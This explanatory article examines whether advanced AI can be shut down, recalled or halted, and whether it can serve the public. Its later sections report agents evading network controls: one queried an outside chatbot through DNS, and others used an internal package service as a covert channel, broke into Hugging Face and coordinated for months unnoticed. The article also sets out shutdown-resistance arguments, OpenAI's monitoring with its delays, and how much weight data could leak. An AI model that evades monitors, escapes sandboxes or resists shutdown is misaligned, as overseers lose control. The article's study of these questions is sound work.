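# Can advanced AI be switched off, and can it serve the public rather than a few firms?

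## What would it mean to switch AI off, or to direct it toward public welfare?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and computer code, make images and, when connected to the right software, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. People in public debate often claim that advanced AI can no longer simply be switched off, and that society must therefore steer it to benefit everyone, not only the companies that build it.

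Both claims contain words with several meanings, so two people can agree that AI "has no off switch" and mean different things by it. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how developers make a model, where they keep it and who can run it.

### How developers make a model, and where it runs

A frontier model learns its behaviour from data; programmers do not write it by hand. They build a network of connected units, feed it enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Pre-training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, the developer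 refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which covers computing power (known as compute), data and skilled staff.

At the end of training, the developer has a file of numbers called the model weights. Each weight records the strength of one connection in the model's network. The file matters because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, the weights capture what the model has learned. Whoever has the file and enough compute can run the model.

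Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a week's holiday in Portugal. The app sends the request to a data centre, where chips hold a copy of the model's weights in memory. The chips produce the itinerary piece by piece, without changing the weights. A popular service runs many copies at once, often in several places. The company also adds other software around the model, such as a filter for harmful requests or a tool for searching the web. If that software lets the model open a browser and pay with a card, the model might also book the flights. Developers call such a system an AI agent.

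The traveller could also use a model without going through the company. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. The traveller can then run a copy on their own machine, and the developer never learns of the request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open weights let users keep sensitive data to themselves, outsiders test the model for flaws, and small groups adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. A home computer can run only the smaller models, though. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that serving and modifying the largest ones still takes expertise and resources that few people have.

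Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and a very large stock of chips, but copying the finished file takes almost nothing. One company can account for every copy until the model is released, after which nobody can.

### Shutdown, recall and halt

Shutdown means stopping the running copies of an AI system. A developer that hosts its own model can do this directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, revoking a customer's access and discontinuing the model among the things a host can do. If the model were shut down, the traveller would see an error message and have to plan the holiday another way. Whether an AI agent might act to prevent its own shutdown is a separate question. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, argued that it might, because staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one that helps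 with almost any other goal.

Recalling a model, which means removing it from use everywhere, including the copies that other people hold, is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that once the public can download a model's weights, there is no way to roll back every copy. GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can take a file down. This deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file can keep running it or post it elsewhere. People can also strip the safety features from a copy and share the altered version in the same way.

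A developer may lose the ability to recall a model without choosing to. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Meta at first restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later someone had leaked them onto a file-sharing network. Theft would have the same effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Another developer can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the stronger model's answers. The student still works if the stronger model is later deleted.

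SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the difference between shutdown and recall. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes as a kill switch for all model instances under the developer's control. The text of the bill, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, counted even an unmodified copy as a "derivative" of the original model, so the requirement covered copies, but only those the developer controlled. It did not cover a copy downloaded to a stranger's server, and could hardly have done so, since no developer has the means to reach that server.

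A halt stops one developer, or all of them, from developing more capable models, but leaves existing models running. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, called for a halt after OpenAI's agents got around the company's restrictions on internet access. Later that month, the senator unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A ban on superintelligence applies to systems that developers have not yet built, so existing ones, such as the holiday planner, could keep running.

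"AI cannot be switched off" may therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another, even for a single model. If an open-weight model has been downloaded a million times, each holder can shut down their own copy if they want to, but recalling every copy is impossible. For a hosted model whose weights were never released, shutdown and recall are nearly the same, because the developer can close the service and delete the file. The model is then gone unless somebody has stolen or distilled it. Even if the model is gone, a halt to development can fail because rivals carry on and can build on published research without the original files. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a technique for cloning artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person reproduced it in 11 days and released it to everyone. Conversely, governments that could never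 recall an old model might still prevent the training of a new one.

The claim that AI cannot be switched off can mean that published files cannot be recalled, which is a fact about copying, or that a halt is impossible, which usually describes a choice. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complained that industry and government both claim they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of a race with China. The essay's subtitle calls this a myth. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, published a joint statement with AI experts and Nobel laureates that rejects the claim that governments cannot regulate AI. If those critics are right, the obstacle to a halt is political. It may still be large, but it can change, unlike the fact that published files cannot be recalled.

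Popular writing also uses "off switch" more loosely. *AI Has No Off Switch* (Fowler, 2026) covers a drone strike in Ukraine, AI-written menus, a forest that Google cleared in Finland for a data centre, and a woman whom police dragged across the floor of a council meeting in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Its complaint is mostly that the people affected have no say in how far the technology spreads, and a company's ability to shut down its own servers would not give them that say.

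### Three meanings of public welfare

Fowler's complaint is about who decides what developers build. Others who want AI to serve the public are concerned with the separate questions of who receives the financial gains and who bears the harm.

In a related analysis, Seger and colleagues found that AI companies used "democratising" AI to mean four things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and a wider say in governing it. Use and profits are ways of sharing gains, while governance and, in part, development are about decisions. Harm is not a separate item on their list, although it is the main reason they give for sometimes restricting access. Their central finding is that the four can conflict. For example, if the public decides to restrict access to a dangerous model, respecting that decision means fewer people can build on the model.

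A policy can therefore do well on one count and badly on the others. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues discuss, an AI company would bind itself to give away a meaningful share of its profits in any year when they exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. That would share the gains, perhaps on a vast scale, but the company would still decide alone what to build, and people would be no better protected from injury by its products.

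Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the open release of its image generator by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such a powerful technology. The release did give many people access to the model. But as Seger and colleagues point out, his defence left open who should decide whether to release it, and in this case one company decided for everybody, including the people whom misuse would hurt.

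Restricting access to an AI system can sometimes spread its benefits better than opening it to everyone. Software that searches for new medicines is useful to few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, and others can use it to search for new poisons. Seger and colleagues suggest that a designated user could run such a system under controls, while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them. This arrangement still lacks a fair way to choose the designated user.

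The harm from AI is often local. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that electricity demand from data centres rose 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent. A town that can refuse a data centre has real power over a local burden, but refusing gives it no share of the profits and no influence over what the models do, since the company can build elsewhere. Daly would also have schools and public agencies publish, before they sign an AI contract, who can suspend the system if something goes wrong. At the scale of a school district, deciding who can switch a system off is part of public control.

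### The argument in numbered premises

Some campaigners combine the two claims. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for laws against "runaway AI" and for technology centred on the public rather than a few billionaires. Akrawi (2026), in *AI: Private ownership, collective risks*, begins with a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the danger to human life, then argues for turning AI into a common good. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, also wants superintelligence to stay under human control and benefit people broadly, with governance that extends beyond a few companies.

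Set out in steps, the popular argument runs:

1. Advanced AI cannot be switched off.
2. So people must steer it.
3. A few firms steer it now.
4. So the public must share in the control of AI, or in its gains.

Premise 1 depends on whether an AI system would have reason to resist being switched off, whether people could physically stop one that is running, and whether those in charge would choose to. Premise 2 assumes that somebody can steer AI. Whether that is true depends on whether the companies' own structures and promises bind them to the public, and whether governments can steer or halt frontier AI where the companies will not. Testing premise 3 requires measuring how far control of AI is concentrated in a few firms and explaining why. Daly cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, but "industry" includes many companies,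 so the figure doesn't show whether a few firms are in control. Premise 4 depends on whether a public stake in AI companies, openly published models, or models built by public bodies would work as remedies. Open models also bear on premise 1, because switching them off would depend on whether published copies can be recalled.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is weaker than it sounds. If nobody can halt the development of AI, steering it is the natural fallback. But if an AI system could defeat every attempt to shut it down, it could presumably defeat attempts to steer it too. Recall raises a different problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that once weights are public, the question becomes whether anyone can still control what others do with them. A few firms do not steer such a model, so premise 3 fails for it. The four steps fit together best when "off" means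 halting development. Even if people can stop AI, they still have reason to steer it, just as drivers steer cars they can stop.

The second half of the argument does not depend on the first. Moving from premise 3 to premise 4 requires only the moral claim that people whom a technology affects should have a say in it or a share of what it earns. The security expert Schneier made the case in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), arguing that AI steered by corporations tends to reflect their interests. Senator Sanders based his case on jobs and wealth in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (2025), about a year before he warned of an AI that escapes human control.

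Some writers want AI to serve the public but distrust the focus on switching it off, because they see its owners as the threat. Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* states this view in its title. Diéguez (2026), in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, argues that the real danger is the elite that controls AI, and that it stirs up fear of an apocalypse to escape regulation. Derechos Digitales' *Ni destructora ni salvadora* similarly argues that the story of an all-powerful machine helps companies avoid responsibility and attract investment. For these critics, the case for shared control would hold even if AI were proved easy to shut down.

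It might even strengthen that case, because a working off switch gives power to whoever holds it. While only a few companies have the weights, stopping a model is comparatively simple, and those companies decide whether to do it. If thousands of people have copies, no company has that power over the rest, and nobody can recall the model.

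## Would an AI system have reason to resist being switched off?

The case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown supposes only that a machine with a goal can work out that it must be running to achieve it. The machine need not fear death or be programmed to protect itself. Omohundro (2007) made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which lists self-protection among several tendencies that advanced systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would rate any action that leads to its being turned off very badly, because it could then play no more games. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, though some people in lecture audiences angrily disputed it.

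### The argument from instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a machine that fetches coffee, in a passage that Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The machine has a goal, fetching the coffee, and takes whichever action it predicts will best achieve it.
2. It can predict that if someone switches it off on the way, the coffee will not arrive.
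3. Some action open to it, such as disabling the switch, makes this less likely.
4. That action costs less coffee than it saves.
5. So the machine disables the switch.

Russell extends the coffee argument to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. But each step of the argument assumes something about the machine, and plenty of working software doesn't meet those assumptions.

The first two steps need a goal and some foresight. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk by Omohundro, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The third step needs the power to prevent a shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no means of stopping them, so what it wants makes no difference to whether it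 shuts down. (Thornley uses "know" and "want" as shorthand for acting as if one knew and wanted.) The fourth step needs resistance to be worth the effort. If the risk of being switched off were tiny, a machine told to get coffee might do better to carry on with that task than to resist.

A more serious gap is that the argument ignores the machine's other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have many goals, and that what helps with one may damage another. If the coffee machine also has the goal of doing as the household asks, disabling the switch serves the first goal but defeats the second. Whether the machine would disable the switch depends on how much weight each goal carries, which the argument doesn't specify. Thorstad adds that predicting a catastrophe from the argument requires the stronger premise that the system would resist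 shutdown even if carrying on would destroy humanity, although such a disaster would also ruin many of the goals a system might have.

The argument therefore establishes a pressure that designers have to deal with, and Omohundro, by writing "unless", allows that they might succeed. The same pressure applies to attempts to change a system's goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a system will usually achieve less of its present goal if programmers give it a new one. By default it therefore has an incentive to keep the old goal, even if it understands that the programmers chose that goal by mistake.

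Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives. At the least, a corrigible system tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and it preserves the programmers' control over any systems it creates.

Soares and colleagues think that penalising a system for deception, and more heavily for blocking the shutdown button, is a poor way to prevent resistance. The system still stands to gain from keeping its goal, so it has reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They write that an engineer whose toaster burns the bread should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather have a system with no incentive to resist.

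### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) describes such a system in a very simple model. The robot has no goal of its own. It aims at whatever is good for a particular human, but is unsure what that is. The human knows, but cannot write it all down.

The robot is considering an act and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can defer by announcing the act and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

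Suppose the robot is the holiday-planning agent, and it has found a cheap, non-refundable flight. Booking it is worth +10 if the flight suits the traveller (probability 0.8) and −20 if it falls on the wrong dates (probability 0.2).

| The agent's choice | Flight suits (0.8) | Flight does not suit (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
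| Defer to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A traveller who never makes mistakes would let the good booking through and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The agent therefore does better if it doesn't disable its off switch.

The result holds for any numbers. If *U* is the value of the act, a faultless human replaces every negative *U* with zero, so deferring is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). That is never less than the better of the other two options, which is max(average *U*, 0), and it is strictly more whenever the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot learns something about *U* from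 whether the human presses the switch.

An agent that is already certain learns nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure that the flight suits the traveller, booking at once is worth 10, and so is deferring to a traveller who never makes mistakes. If there is any chance that the traveller will stop a good booking by mistake, deferring is worse than booking at once.

The uncertain robot also has less reason to defer when the human makes mistakes. If the traveller judges wrongly at rate *e*, a good booking goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, which exceeds the 4 from booking without asking only while *e* is below one third. With one mistake in ten, deferring is still worth 6.8. If the traveller decides by tossing a coin, it is worth 2, and an agent that cares only about the traveller's good has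 reason to book without asking. People would sometimes want a machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch.

To study human error, *The Off-Switch Game* assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions, allowing the robot any belief about the act and the human any pattern of error. It treats a fallible human as a player who, with some probability, prefers the opposite of what is good for them. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how reliable the human is in each of those two cases.

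In this example, at least, the agent has most reason to bypass a supervisor who is too nervous to approve good flights. Suppose the traveller wrongly refuses a good flight with probability *x* and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability *y*. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − *x*) − 4*y*, which beats booking at once when 2*x* + *y* is less than 1, so needless refusals count double. A traveller who approves everything leaves the agent with 4, the same as if it had never asked. One who refuses more than half of the good flights gives the agent a reason to stop asking, even if they catch every bad one.

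*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related result that, if the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The practical advice is to avoid building systems on machine-learning models that ignore their own uncertainty. But designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence in its own judgement is less valuable to its user, and that this loss grows with the number of options the robot has.

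The hardest condition to guarantee in practice is that the robot is aiming at the human's good. Soares and colleagues had already described how uncertainty can fail without this. Their imaginary system is uncertain how to maximise people's "internal satisfaction", and its programmers expect to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. Instead it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to turn it off before it has drugged them. The system is unsure of the facts but certain of the wrong rule for interpreting them. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, makes the same reservation about the off-switch result, which needs a correctly specified model of what the human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that the human is the only source of information in their game. A robot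 that could learn from another source whether the act was good might disable the switch before finding out.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents, including those not trying to serve anybody. An agent faces a shutdown button and can leave it alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise works competently.

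According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The proof relies on six conditions. Most are ordinary consistency requirements: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, it prefers a higher chance of getting what it wants, and it thinks at least one step ahead. One condition is specific to this problem, which is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself and cares only about the results.

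The second theorem shows that an agent will rarely be indifferent about the button if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The smallest improvement to either prospect breaks exact indifference. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which might discover from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. There are 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long run. Since the agent prefers more facts to fewer within each length, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. It is therefore indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least 30, and shutdown determines the length of the run.

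Tampering takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. The third theorem concerns how much an agent would sacrifice to do it. A useful fact-finding agent ought to be patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today. If it learns that people will shut it down tomorrow unless it spends today preventing them, it will give up today's 50 facts to save tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would give up more to prevent the shutdown.

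Patience is therefore a problem for shutdown, but it is also a large part of what makes an agent useful. An agent with no patience would grab whatever it could at the next moment and ignore everything after that. Thornley expects people would see it as "flailing wildly". Designers could settle for agents with a little patience, but each reduction in patience would make the agents less useful, and designers would still have to ensure that tampering always required a greater sacrifice than the agents would accept.

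Another option is to train agents to dislike tampering, which breaks the condition that they look only at results. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak when the stakes were high, and nobody understands these systems well enough to check. Developers could try to fix the weak dislike by ranking obedience to a stop command above any amount of success at the task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scheme of this sort by Benavoli and notes that the surrounding infrastructure must be able to cope when the system stops. If the system runs a hospital's ventilators, for instance, something else must be able to take over.

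Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the most important event, a person asking the system to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk than not, but it drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem deals with what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it anything. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that gives any weight to what people want will consider continuing worse after a request than without one. Thornley argues that nobody knows how to build a system that always does what people want. Thorstad grants this but thinks that failing to always do what people want is very different from bringing about a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

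This is a good reply to predictions of catastrophe, which are Thorstad's target, but it is less reassuring about smaller cases. A company may want to stop an agent because it is wasting money or because a better one is available. The request then gives the agent no evidence of a disaster that would outweigh its reason to finish its work. Whether it complies depends on how much weight it gives the request itself.

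### Designs that would remove the incentive

Thornley regards the theorems as a guide for designers, since an agent that is sure to leave the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Several proposals can be read as ways to violate one.

The oldest approach is utility indifference, which gives the agent a reward for shutdown that exactly makes up for what it loses. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts with a guard holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A clever enough AI would target the detonator or the guard, unless somebody had made it indifferent to being destroyed. Soares and colleagues show why the reward has to be exact. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it goes on working and faces an even chance of shutdown. By tampering, it can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90, but it loses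 5 points if it keeps running.

If shutdown is worth 40 to the agent, leaving the button alone is worth 70 and blocking it is worth 89.5, so the agent blocks it. If shutdown is worth 150, leaving the button alone is worth 125 and getting somebody to press it is worth 144.5. Soares and colleagues consider this second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. If shutdown is worth exactly 100, leaving the button alone is worth 100, blocking it is worth 95.5 and getting somebody to press it is worth 99.5, so the agent has no reason to do either.

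An indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain the button or repair its wiring if it fails, although Soares and colleagues include repairing safety measures in their definition of corrigible. Casper reports that a later method built on such compensating rewards met their formal criteria, but only if the agent could not affect the function that sets the rewards. A very capable agent might be able to affect that function.

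Thornley favors giving up the requirement that an agent's preferences be complete. An agent can then lack a preference between two prospects without being exactly indifferent, so a small improvement to one need not make the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes that the agent have preferences only between histories of the same length. It would rather discover five facts than four before a given shutdown time, but it has no preference about when shutdown comes, and so no reason to give anything up to delay it.

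Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid. The agents could postpone shutdown by stepping on a button. The researchers scored each agent on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness was the share of the available coins it collected, given how long the game lasted. Neutrality was the entropy of its game lengths, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. Entropy is highest when every length is equally likely. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

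The objection is that an agent can score perfectly and still perform badly. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred, a neutral agent picks between them at random and averages 50.5, whereas an ordinary agent would take the hundred. Thorstad shows that this loss can grow without limit, and calls it a safety tax that may not be worth accepting. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also objects that such an agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The paper proposes a rival method that designers could apply to any goal, whereas the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to serve a human.

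Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers that prevent this until they have done useful work. If designers worry about hacking, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. A system that learns to break codes would then open the safe and switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is a safer goal than most, because a system that achieves it does nothing more. A machine told to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, might go on making spares forever in case it had miscounted.

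Soares and colleagues warned that a system might provoke people into pressing its shutdown button, and systems designed to seek shutdown have a built-in incentive to do so. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this danger is not so serious. They note that if such a system tried to overpower people before shutting down, people who noticed could always let it shut down at once. That would end the immediate danger, but it would also make threats a reliable way for the system to get shut down. Training might also go wrong. A system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it an incentive to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it without being shut down.

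Conitzer develops the idea by placing one sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a system can reach, inside another. The designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak enough that a system with any worrying ability can escape it, and they put a shutdown button just outside. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. The system's first goal is to press the button, and if it can't, its second goal is to be helpful. If the designers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that shuts the system down on a single visit, and give the system the address.

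Conitzer then identifies four strong assumptions needed for this to be safe. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers must try out a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one. That system must press the button immediately, and people must then stop creating stronger AI. If all four hold, nobody builds a dangerous system, because a weaker one will have shut itself down first. But a sudden jump in ability would break the second assumption, and an impatient developer who strengthened the inner sandbox and started again would break the fourth. *The Law of Stop* singles out the fourth as the one no engineer can guarantee.

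Conitzer presents the design as one safeguard to combine with others and acknowledges its drawbacks. A system might waste time trying to escape. People might also come to depend on a system that had worked for years, then lose it when it finds the button.

### How well the models fit trained language models

These models all describe agents with orderly preferences. Nobody writes such preferences into a frontier language model, whose behavior comes from its training. Conitzer notes that when a user gives it a goal in a prompt, the prompt only partly determines the output. A model that has learned in training to complete every objective might respond to "shut down first, and failing that, do this task" by delaying the shutdown until it has done the task.

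Omohundro argued that advanced systems should come to resemble ideal agents anyway. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and money without ever being better off. A system able to inspect and improve itself would find and remove such inconsistencies, and end up behaving like a rational economic agent. This is a reason to expect systems that rewrite themselves to become more like rational agents, but it applies much less to a model that developers train, release and replace, and whose inconsistencies may not harm it.

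A mathematical argument can also fail because it assumes too little about training. In a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, training fixes an agent's behaviour only in situations it has met, and all sets of values that fit the training are equally likely. Most of those values favour staying on, because staying on leaves more possibilities open than shutting down. Thorstad objects that trained models carry lessons over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to respect requests to stop may also respect a new kind of request.

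Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Thorstad accepts this as evidence that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations, but not as evidence that they would do so when the result would be catastrophic.

The models of ideal agents are therefore more useful for identifying which properties to worry about than for forecasting what a given chatbot will do. Developers are working to increase those properties. As Thornley observes, the leading laboratories are trying to build agents that understand the wider world and pursue goals in it, and customers will pay more for an agent that plans ahead and finishes long jobs. The same training also teaches models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. When a request to stop arrives halfway through a task, the training to finish conflicts with the training to obey. No theorem settles which is stronger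 in a particular model, so developers have to test for it. A model that did resist would still need a practical way to keep people from cutting its power.

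## Could people physically stop an AI system that is running?

An AI system runs on chips, so it stops when they lose power, however capable it is. To stop it, people have to know which machines it is running on and get to them in time. That can take under a minute or be close to impossible, depending on where its copies are.

### One data centre under its owner's control

The easiest system to stop is one that runs in a single data centre whose owner wants it off, because the owner knows where the machines are and needs nobody's permission. To cut the power, staff would have to disconnect the backup batteries and generators as well as the mains supply, and everything else in the building would stop too. Companies therefore usually stop a model through software and keep the power switch in reserve.

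OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to public release. For research, OpenAI relies partly on a central system called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system connects every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

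A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a running job. Monitoring software checks the model's reasoning and actions, and if it detects something dangerous, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. A job must repeatedly request more output from the company's servers. At the next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The rejection can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

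If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again, which engineers call "failing closed". This removes an obvious way for a model to resist being switched off, since a model that disabled Control Room would also stop itself. The rule covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

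The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring software gives the order, and an incident in September 2026 shows how long that can take. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's connection to DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August the company had announced it would halt any flagged job if staff could not confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

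The earlier delay matters more because a model could send out far more data during it. DeepSeek's R1, one of the larger open-weight models, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, a model could send out about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds, a small part of such a file. In two and a half hours it could send more than 11,000 gigabytes, or about 16 complete copies. The DNS route that the agent found in September would have carried far less, but a worse leak might carry a comparable amount.

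OpenAI was slow to notice a problem with its models in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the model-sharing company Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agents had been writing files to an internal service for managing software packages, which they used as a message board and as a route to the internet. That service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had by then been working together for months without employees knowing. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only the jobs it considered riskiest. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called keeping track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

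Once it knew, OpenAI paused frontier models across its research clusters in runs where they could execute code. It now monitors all research use of its frontier models. eWeek reports that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the jobs use.

Control Room does not cover the public versions of OpenAI's models. Those run on a separate, more centralised system with its own way of taking a model down, 凤凰网 reports. Stopping a model also cannot undo what it has already done, such as sending a message or breaking into another company. And if somebody has copied the weights to a machine outside OpenAI, the software there does not need Control Room's permission to run them.

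### One model in many data centres

The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. This is mostly an administrative difficulty for a company that wants to stop its own model. The company has to know where it has installed the model, and it can send a shutdown order to every site over its own network.

Other companies may also have to act, because some, for instance Amazon and Google, sell access to Anthropic's Claude through their own cloud services. Customers' systems also have to handle the shutdown. If the holiday-planning agent stops after paying for the flights but before booking a hotel, the traveller is left with a half-booked trip. The consequences are worse if the model is helping to run a power grid, and an owner who fears them may delay shutting it down.

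An owner can also lose control of part of its own network. Before OpenAI releases a model, employees try it in their daily work, outside the isolated research environment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model at this stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and some of its infrastructure, and OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a large increase in risk. A model with such access might be able to bypass the software that checks permissions and start a copy of itself on company machines. Staff would then have to find the chips running the copy or power down whole data center halls.

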